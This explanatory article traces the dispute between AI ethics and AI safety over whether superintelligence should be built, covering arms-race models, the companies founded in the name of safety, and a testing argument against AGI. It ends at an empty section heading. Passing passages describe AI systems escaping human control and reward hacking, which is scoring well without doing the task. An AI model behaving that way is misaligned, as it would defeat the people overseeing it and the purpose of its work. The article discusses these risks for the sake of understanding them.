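# The split between AI ethics and AI safety over whether advanced AI should be built

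## The two communities and the questions between them

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Researchers in AI ethics study systems already in use and the bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power that come with them. Researchers in AI safety study how very capable AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and how to prevent that. Both communities warn about AI, but they disagree about what to do. Many safety researchers set out to build a machine far more intelligent than people and to make it safe, while many ethicists rejected that goal. Since about 2022, a growing part of the safety community has also called for a halt or a ban, though often not for the ethicists' reasons.

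### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the donors behind AI safety, defines it more strictly as AI that is better than humans at any cognitive task. In 2018 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That standard is easier to meet, since software could do most paid jobs and still be worse than people at many other tasks. The difference matters to the dispute because OpenAI's definition makes paid work the measure of success, so someone who studies labour exploitation can object to the goal without holding any view about machines escaping control.

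Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive task. (Since September 2026 the White House has used "Super Intelligence" more broadly, as a name for all AI.) Some critics object more to how people use the word than to its definition. The glossary in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) comes with a warning against treating superintelligence as inevitable.

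Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that the word suggests bringing two well-defined things into line, when it is often unclear whether an AI should follow what people say they want or what is in their interest. The two can differ, for example, when people who have learned to expect little ask for less than they need.

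An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause.

### AI ethics up to about 2020

People have criticized computing since its early decades. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Kansas City police began using a computer in the 1960s to help decide where to send officers. The data included the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area, and its use led to heavier surveillance and policing of the city's Black residents. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped automate American banking, argued that computers had reinforced existing power from the beginning.

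AI ethics took its present shape in the 2010s, as researchers showed that face-recognition software made more mistakes with Black women than with white men, and that automated welfare decisions harmed the most vulnerable people most. Birhane and colleagues trace the scholarship to three overlapping sources: Western moral philosophy, mathematics and statistics, and critical studies of data and algorithms. A statistician might define fairness with an equation, such as one requiring a program's errors to fall equally on two groups, and adjust the program until the equation holds. There are many such equations, and they are typically incompatible with one another. A critical scholar is more likely to ask who bought the program and who has to live with its decisions. Birhane and colleagues side with the critical scholars. After analysing 526 conference papers, they judged the field's attention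 to marginalised groups shallow.

Those papers came from the field's two main venues, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Both began in 2018, and by July 2025 they had published 1,775 papers between them, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance. Members who answered its survey also worried about the conference's ties to industry, though only 60 of the 918 people who received it replied.

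Foundations paid for part of the work. According to Harvard Law School, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others put up $27 million in 2017 for an Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with centres at Harvard and MIT as its anchor institutions. The first grants went to nine organisations for work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*.

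### AI safety up to about 2020

Safety researchers can also trace their concerns back to the 1960s. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) points to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine able to design better machines would improve itself repeatedly and leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

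The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up AGI. Campos and Schiff write that it turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence could do great harm and even cause extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) calls the book the outstanding modern classic on existential risk from AI.

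Early work of this kind was mostly philosophy. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and other researchers turned some of it into a programme for the laboratory with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list the five problems it set:

- negative side effects, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal;
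- reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise more work than they have time to check;
- safe exploration, or trying things out without doing something disastrous;
- distributional shift, or conditions that differ from those in training.

All five could be studied in experiments on systems that existed in 2016, though researchers often studied them because they worried about much stronger systems.

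Safety researchers had no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to their field. To assemble a body of safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection. Much of the discussion took place on web forums such as LessWrong. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community held together by forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* grants that these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but suggests they also lost some of its strengths.

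The money came largely from technology fortunes and from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute in 2015. A year later the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky, who then headed the foundation, judged the cause extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. By Campos and Schiff's count, the foundation had granted $330 million in the field by 2023. That is about twelve times the starting sum of the 2017 ethics fund, but universities and companies also pay for research in both fields, so the figures don't compare whole budgets. Open Philanthropy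 also gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI.

### Four questions

People who argue about whether anyone should build superintelligence are often arguing about different questions. There are at least four, and answering one rarely settles the others.

**Can anyone build it?** Häggström argues that building advanced AI must be possible. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, and it would be bizarre if that search had happened to find the best possible mind. If intelligence is a matter of processing information, engineers should be able to match human intelligence and then surpass it. Someone who thinks intelligence is exclusively biological will reject this argument. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show when AGI will be built, and many people who call AGI "hype" are talking about timing or the limits of current methods.

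**Can its makers make it safe?** This is the question of alignment. According to Roytburg and Miller, Yudkowsky believes that any superintelligence derived from current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Other safety researchers think the technical problems are hard but tractable, especially if capabilities grow gradually enough for people to learn as they go.

**Would it be good if it were safe?** An aligned machine, one that did exactly what its owner wanted, could still leave many people worse off if it put most people out of work or gave its owner enormous power.

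**Who may decide?** Even if a superintelligence would be safe and do a great deal of good, a company might still have no right to build one without the agreement of everyone who would have to live with it.

The table gives the answers under four simplified positions. Accelerationists believe that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that restraint is the greater danger. Advocates of a ban may want it to be permanent or conditional, meaning that governments could lift it once stated conditions are met.

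| Position | Can anyone build it? | Can its makers make it safe? | Would it be good if safe? | Who may decide? | So, build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist who thinks AGI is hype | Not in the foreseeable future | A distraction from systems already in use | Doubtful: good for whom? | The people AI affects, through public institutions | No: the attempt wastes resources and does harm now |
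| Researcher who wants to build it safely | Yes, perhaps soon | Yes, with enough work | Yes, enormously | Developers, under some public oversight | Yes, with care |
| Advocate of a ban | Yes, perhaps soon | Not with current methods, perhaps never | Advocates disagree | Governments acting together, not companies | No: someone would succeed and then lose control of it |
| Accelerationist | Yes, the sooner the better | Yes, or safe enough | Yes | Whoever is able to build it | Yes, fast |

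The sceptical ethicist and the advocate of a ban both oppose building advanced AI, but for incompatible reasons. If the sceptic is right, a treaty against superintelligence forbids something nobody can make, and it may help companies advertise their products as powerful. If the advocate is right, dismissing the technology as hype wastes the time left to prevent a disaster. The two could sign the same petition and still disagree completely about what a more capable model means. The advocate is much closer to the accelerationist than to the sceptic on whether superintelligence is possible.

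Each more capable AI system is evidence against the claim that AGI is hype, but it does not affect doubts about who benefits and who gets to decide. An ethicist can accept that superintelligence is coming and still oppose it on those grounds alone.

### How loose the labels are

Few people fit a row of the table exactly, and the names of the two communities are not much better as a guide to people's views. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who began a year of safety work at OpenAI in 2022, admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms. Häggström, whose research is mostly on the safety side, thinks the two differ largely in emphasis.

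The terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety" don't mark a clean boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. By that standard, an audit of a biased hiring program is safety research. They find that this definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Bristow and colleagues criticise both labels. They argue that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased policing doesn't threaten the safety of the people policed, and that longtermism, which critics in AI ethics tend to reject, is itself a position in ethics.

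Many researchers do both kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller sorted conference paper authors by keyword, and of the 4,564 with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. The test is generous, since a single term from the other field makes an author "mixed". The study also found that specialists in the two fields rarely write papers together. Many other people who work on AI belong to neither community.

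### Near-term against long-term

Before the dispute became well known, scholars usually described it as a disagreement over whether to focus on the near or the distant future. Baum divided AI experts into "presentists", who wanted attention for existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it for radically transformative AI later on. The presentists had different reasons. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, was criticising the industry's products, and in 2016 she called worry about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism built into existing systems. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the same worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought the future was too uncertain to work on productively. Baum adds that most AI researchers were presentists simply because speculation about the far future fell outside normal science and could damage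 their reputations.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, accepted the two labels but called the divide a mistake. They put immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, on one side and less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities, on the other. They thought that policies and collaborations formed around today's problems could shape what happens much later, and that people working on those problems could use the forecasting done by those who looked further ahead.

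A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels were part of the problem. "Near-term" and "long-term" combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. The answers don't always go together. An algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, and researchers who thought in terms of two camps were liable to overlook such distant effects of present systems. The labels also led to bad arguments. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's case had never depended on its coming soon.

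In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. By 2024, Häggström reports, estimates were often in single-digit years, and they tended to be shortest in and around San Francisco, where the leading companies are. He proposed dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term", because calling something "long-term" invites confusion when many leading experts think it may happen this decade. The proposal does not depend on those experts being right, because a researcher who expects superintelligence in five years is worried about the near future either way. "Near-term" had never suited work on bias and inequality either. Bristow and colleagues note that these problems will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the label can make people who work on them sound short-sighted.

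## Why AI safety set out to build a safe superintelligence

### Friendly AI

MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute when it turned from speeding up AGI to studying its dangers. It now dates the change to between 2000 and 2003, somewhat earlier than Campos and Schiff do. In those years Yudkowsky realised that a machine smarter than people might not share their values, but he did not conclude that nobody should build one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to design a benevolent machine, and he saw no good reason why such a machine shouldn't then become superintelligent as fast as it could.

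Yudkowsky used the term "friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He ruled out safeguards that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they would fail as the AI improved. He also assumed that nobody could restrain a superintelligence by force, so he thought safety had to come from the AI's own goals. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI with good goals should likewise keep them when it rewrites its own code. The hard part is giving it good goals to begin with, because human values are complicated and nobody can list them by introspection.

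Yudkowsky did consider prevention. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed that humanity "relinquish" AI and some other dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky wrote a reply. He objected to the word "we" because it implied a unity that humanity doesn't have. He argued that if most countries banned AI, computers would keep getting faster, which would put AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and eventually of a lone hacker. He also said that anyone who thought the world could give up computing power should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He thought regulation was little better. He expected Congress to demand unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he doubted that any law could both guarantee friendliness and be checkable in court.

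He had another reason not to wait. Faster computers make AI easier to build, because brute force can replace insight, but they don't obviously make it easier to make AI friendly. A delay could therefore increase the number of people able to build AI without increasing the number able to build it safely. This argument is weaker if people use the delay to work out how to make AI safe. In 2001 Yudkowsky didn't think that would take long. He expected even a hurried project to spend less than a tenth as much programming effort on friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would fall only slightly behind a careless one.

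The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected almost at once, calling it a fundamental error to overlook the role politics would have to play in making AI safe (*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, 2003). The institute kept its position. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues held that the benefits of AI, and the advantage it would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They also wanted research on how to avoid an arms race, because the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win it.

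### The 2014 book and the 2015 meeting

*The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, reports that few AI researchers worried about AI safety at the start of 2015. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the year before, was gaining readers. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably achieve whatever goals it had, so its makers would need to get those goals right beforehand. In January 2015 the institute held a conference on safety for AI researchers in Puerto Rico. An accompanying open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It did not ask anyone to stop building more capable systems, so people who were building them could sign it. Musk then gave $10 million for safety research.

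By December the subject had reached one of the main machine learning conferences. At a symposium there, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of Baidu thought AGI was too distant to spend time on. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered that if such a big change was coming, it was only responsible to prepare for it. Conn found that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety and hardly at all about whether to do it. She doesn't report anyone asking whether to build AGI.

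### Companies founded in the name of safety

Three of the companies that later led the race to AGI had founders who cited AGI's dangers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to AI safety, told their history in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022). The title comes from a joke about a world where oil companies and environmental campaigners belong to one friendly community and go to the same parties.

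DeepMind was founded first, in 2010. Legg, one of its co-founders, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Another, Demis Hassabis, has said that as superintelligence drew near, it might be best to pause and have the world's greatest mathematicians study the systems in detail. Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take their time because nobody else would be close to building superintelligence. Google bought the company in 2014.

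OpenAI followed in December 2015, partly because its founders didn't want Google to get there first. In an email to Musk that year, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with AGI. In its milder public announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do. Brockman, in *The OpenAI Mission*, names the dangers he and his co-founders had in mind: an AGI with badly specified goals, malicious people taking one over, and an economy that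 grows out of control without improving anyone's life. He thought people should address such risks before AGI existed, because powerful systems are hard to change once they are in use.

OpenAI's founders had distrusted DeepMind, and in 2021 a group of safety researchers left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which they presented as more careful still. Alexander writes that most of Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022 came from effective altruists and rationalists (the community around the forum LessWrong) who found that pitch convincing. Musk later fell out with OpenAI too and started his own company, xAI. Hagy (2023) reported in *Fortune* that by July 2023 Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a safe superintelligence.

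The founders who professed these motives also stood to gain money and fame. Still, the motives were probably not just marketing, because Altman's email was private and its argument was close to the one Yudkowsky had made against Joy fourteen years earlier.

### The case for building, and what is wrong with it

The argument has three premises:

1. A safe superintelligence would bring very large benefits.
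2. If careful people don't build a superintelligence, someone else will.
3. A careful builder is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one.

Therefore careful people should build it.

Yudkowsky hoped a safe superintelligence would end involuntary pain and death. The 2010 paper mentions the narrower benefits of curing diseases and averting nuclear war. The philosopher Nick Beckstead added in 2015 that an AI able to deal with other global dangers would shorten the world's exposure to them, so building it sooner could lower the total risk.

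One objection is that people may not need a superintelligence for much of this. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks it plausible that narrow systems designed for medicine could do a lot for health and longevity. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers and studies the likely course of the technology. Another objection is that most of the benefits can wait. A cure that arrives thirty years late is still a cure for everyone born afterwards, though not for people who die in the meantime. The premise therefore gives a reason to build a safe superintelligence eventually, and a much weaker one to hurry. (Whether the benefits would be good for everyone is a separate moral question.)

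**Someone will build it anyway.** Bostrom's book contains a general version of this premise, the "technological completion conjecture". It holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It gives no timeline, so a technology could take ten years or two hundred to arrive.

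Grace answers by listing valuable technologies that people have slowed or mostly left alone because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone or genetically modify humans, even though a country that did might gain an edge. Someone in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. People can also be slow to develop a valuable technology when nobody is holding them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

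These cases show that a useful technology isn't bound to arrive as soon as it is possible. They are weaker evidence that AI can be delayed, because many governments and companies expect AI to determine who holds power, whereas a country that refuses to clone people doesn't expect to lose power to one that does. Yudkowsky argued in 2022, in a passage Grace quotes, that the necessary chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, so he expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader being able to. Restraint by the leaders would then only delay the danger briefly. Grace replies that a brief delay may be worth having, since research continues, politics changes, and the public can change its mind quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020.

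A careful builder is better than a reckless one only if it knows how to make AI safe. If nobody has solved alignment, both may lose control of what they build. Grace doubted that the sentiments of the people who switch the machine on make much difference. A year later, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) warned that one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself.

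A builder may also become less careful. In 2022 Alexander observed that Google had been taking away DeepMind's autonomy, and he didn't know whether the ideals of DeepMind's founders still had any influence. He thought it was "probably only a matter of time" before the same happened to Anthropic.

The most damaging objection is that careful builders can speed up the race. DeepMind's founders could hope to take their time only while nobody else was close. OpenAI's founders ended that, and Alexander thinks they probably started the race. Once ChatGPT had shown what the technology could do, others joined in. A commenter on Akash's Effective Altruism Forum post called ChatGPT a compelling demonstration of why to invest in AI, and pointed to a Peking University professor who was urging China to go all in to beat the United States to AGI. Leaving counterfactuals aside, the commenter concluded, "the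 AI Safety community has created the AGI race." But the counterfactuals matter, because Google was already spending heavily on AI before OpenAI existed, and nobody can say how fast it would have gone alone.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose a careful group would run a 15% risk of catastrophe if it built a superintelligence, and a careless group would run a 30% risk. If the careful group builds, it finishes first and the risk is 15%. If it abstains, the risk is 30% multiplied by the chance that a careless group builds one anyway.

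| Chance that others build anyway | Risk if the careful group builds | Risk if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 24% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 15% | 6% |

At 80%, building looks like the responsible choice. If governments reach an agreement that cuts the chance to 20%, building is two and a half times as dangerous as abstaining. The break-even point is 50%, since half of 30% is 15%. Two people who agree on every technical question about AI could still disagree about whether to build it, only because one has more faith in treaties.

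The table assumes that the careful group finishes first, which favors the case for building. If the group has only an even chance of finishing first, building carries a risk of 22.5%, halfway between 15% and 30%, and the break-even chance that others build rises to 75%. If the group does win, but the race forces it to cut corners and raises its own risk from 15% to 25%, abstaining is slightly safer even when the chance that others build is 80%, with a risk of 24% compared with 25% for building.

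However, the table counts only catastrophes, not benefits. If the benefits are large enough and abstaining would lose them permanently, building can be the better choice even below 50%. They change the result much less if abstaining would only postpone them.

The chance that others build also depends partly on what the careful group does. Grace illustrates this with a simple game between two sides. Building uses up 1 unit of a side's resources. If only one side builds, it takes 10 units from the other. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything they have, 10 units each. The table gives one side's average payoff.

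| | The other side builds | The other side refrains |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side refrains | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other. If the other side builds, building loses 6 and refraining loses 10, but if the other side refrains, it is better to refrain too. Neither side therefore has a reason to change course alone, whether both are building or both are refraining, though both are far better off refraining. With these payoffs, the game has this form whenever the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, it is an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does. Above 90%, neither side has any reason to build. Grace made up the payoffs and doesn't claim to know which game the world is in. She argues that whether there is an arms race depends on numbers nobody has established, though people talk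 as if it were obvious.

Safety research is an alternative to both building AGI and abstaining. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of any safety work also benefits the other side. An unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of destroying humanity and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Against an opponent that cares only about speed, a side does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, because losing to an opponent whose AI it has made half safe is better than winning with an unsafe one. This supports doing safety research outside the race, provided that the companies in the race use it.

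### Why slowing down was unwelcome

Safety researchers mostly didn't spend years trying to bring about coordination, even though so much may depend on it. Grace caricatures the history as a conversation in which some people announce that AI might kill everyone, so they will design a perfectly good, godlike AI to prevent it. They give up after 15 years. When someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that they aren't delusional enough to try coordinating so many people.

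Alexander gave the most straightforward defence of this attitude. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most responsive to it, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies like Facebook, whose chief, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings of existential risk irresponsible. American regulation might slow Facebook too, but not China. Alexander asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up these dates and admitted that different ones could change the answer. If the choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of alignment research might matter more than who came first.

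He also thought the safety community had a lot to lose. The AI companies employed safety researchers, paid them well and gave them access to the newest models. AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or friendly towards safety, but might come to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, feared that a push for regulation would fail and leave AI researchers thinking of safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Funding was another reason not to oppose the companies, since Open Philanthropy had funded both the safety field and OpenAI.

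Some of the reasons were more personal. Grace had met people who hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from death, and people who loved technology and found it painful to appear to side with the Luddites. Understanding minds well enough to make one is also fascinating, and obstructing the work of one's friends is unpleasant. Many people associated the phrase "slow down AI" with sabotage or terrorism, though it could equally mean lobbying companies to agree on when to pause. Grace thought the subject had been close to taboo.

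### The debate of 2022

Alexander's post appeared in August 2022 and Grace's in December. Alexander decided against turning on the companies, calling the case for it "pretty slim", but he set out several ways to slow AI without fighting anyone. Companies might accept rules that let only a few of them research AGI, and only slowly. Limits on the use of personal data might slow training. Safety advocates might even join a coalition with labour unions, civil libertarians and campaigners for fair algorithms, which would have put them on the same side as many AI ethicists. When he told policy experts that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than aligning a superintelligence, and he conceded the point.

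Grace's central argument was that safety researchers made enormous efforts to overcome enormous technical difficulties, but treated political difficulties as a reason not to start. She asked them to be equally ambitious about both. She also rejected the idea that pressing for caution betrayed the AI companies. Their researchers had no moral right to endanger everyone, she argued, and many of them were worried too. In a survey she had helped to run, the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. She accepted that companies might retaliate against safety advocates who pushed for delay, but distinguished fear of retaliation from disloyalty. She also argued that if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down, and someone could try telling the Chinese this. She had recently written to about a thousand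 machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied.

Grace was less decisive about the argument that speed is sometimes safer. Steady progress now may prevent a sudden leap later, and if a leading company can pause only once, it might do best to wait until the end, when the systems under study resemble the dangerous ones. Hassabis planned to pause at that stage. His plan works only if the leader is far enough ahead to stop, and each new careful company makes that less likely. Grace thought these considerations could favor either side. She tentatively thought that some effort to slow AI was probably a good idea, and she was firm only that people should stop dismissing it without thought.

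She noticed that people she argued with were moving towards her view. By then, Yudkowsky no longer believed, as he had in 2001, that friendliness would be a small part of the work. MIRI, which had once thought relinquishment almost impossible, later called for a ban. In a later essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander responded to the objection he had called the biggest problem in 2022.

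## Why many AI ethicists reject AGI as a goal

### From large models to the purpose behind them

While safety researchers argued about how to build AGI safely, ethicists were studying the programs that companies hoped would lead to it. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and the title compares it to a parrot that strings likely words together without understanding them. They warned that text from the web overrepresents dominant views and carries biases that can harm marginalised people. They also warned that companies risked "documentation debt", collecting more data than anyone could later describe. They recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost first, choosing data carefully instead of taking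 everything on the web, and researching approaches other than ever larger models.

These were objections to the size of the models and to how companies made them. A company could have followed all the advice and still pursued AGI by other means.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led Google's ethical AI team. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and in December 2020 she lost her job. Google said she had resigned. Gebru says it fired her for her concerns, in a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile P. Torres that Truthdig transcribed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Google fired Mitchell two months after Gebru left, saying Mitchell had broken its security rules. The published paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides for a later talk, Bender (2021) gave Mitchell's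 real name and named three collaborators whom the paper does not list as authors.

The departures made it harder to believe that critics inside a company could change what it built. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to study AI independently of the large technology companies. According to Time, DAIR has studied the poorly paid workers on whom AI companies depend, many of them in the Global South, and the beliefs of people trying to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about those beliefs, examines how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

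Gebru told Torres that she had taken up that question because she felt people who talked about superintelligence were preventing her from doing her job. Ten years earlier, they had been on the fringe of the field, and she could work without dealing with them. By 2023, they were funding and running the companies that made the most widely used systems.

### The testing argument

Gebru and Torres published their case against AGI in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Much of it concerns TESCREAL, their acronym for seven movements that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. But the paper also contains an argument about engineering, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives:

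1. To show that a system is safe, engineers need to know what it is for and where people will use it, so that they can test it under those conditions.
2. AGI has no defined task or conditions of use.
3. Therefore nobody can show that an AGI is safe.
4. Researchers should not build systems that nobody can show to be safe.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI (quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's 2025 summary of their paper).

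Suppose a program looks for one kind of cancer in one kind of breast X-ray. Its developers can collect X-rays from the hospitals that will use it, find out which patients had cancer, and count the program's mistakes. If its error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of reading 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays without a mistake. So if it makes none, the developers can be fairly confident that its error rate is lower. The result holds only for X-rays like those in the sample. When a hospital buys a different scanner or starts screening younger women, the developers know they have to test again, because they wrote down what the first test covered.

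Suppose a company sells a system meant to do anything. One customer asks it to read an X-ray, another to draft a contract, and a third to run a firm's computers. The company can't draw a fair sample of future uses, because people will invent many of them after the release. Three thousand correct exam answers are weak evidence of how often the system will make mistakes with contracts. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) repeat the point that engineers can hardly test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as able to act in any environment.

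When a training dataset is too large to document, developers have less idea of what their model has learned from and where it might fail. The problem that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) calls "documentation debt" is therefore also a safety problem.

### Testing the premises

People trust some things that have no single purpose. A computer processor can run any program, and its manufacturer doesn't try them all, but engineers can test it against a specification that gives the correct result of every basic operation. A language model has no such specification for a good answer. Hospitals also employ doctors without testing them on every possible patient, relying instead on long experience of how people fail, and on licences, supervision and lawsuits. But a language model's flaws, unlike a doctor's, appear in every copy at once. So a defined task isn't always necessary, but a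 maker who does without one needs some substitute.

A system with a defined task can still be unsafe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that companies sell programs that predict crime or choose job applicants without adequate evidence that the programs work. Gebru gives the example of a tool that OpenAI released to tell AI-written text from human writing. She says that people used such tools to accuse innocent students of cheating, and that OpenAI then quietly withdrew its own. Because the tool had only one job, people could find out that it did that job badly. In the best-known research on racial bias in face-analysis programs, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini could count the mistakes of each program they tested in 2018 because it had one fixed task.

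Whether AGI lacks a defined task depends on the definition. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI, similar to those engineers use for self-driving cars, and one could define a level as matching a certain percentage of skilled adults on a list of tasks. That would give testers a finite set of tasks, though people could still disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes. But it would test whether a system is AGI, not whether it is safe. The comparison with cars supports Gebru and Torres, because at every level except the highest, the standard for self-driving cars requires the maker to specify the conditions in which the car can drive itself, for example only on motorways or only in good weather.

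A hospital could also limit the use of a general model rather than the model itself, by allowing it to read only breast X-rays and testing it on those as thoroughly as it would test a specialised program. This might make the hospital safe, but everyone else could still use the same model without those limits.

### What companies test instead

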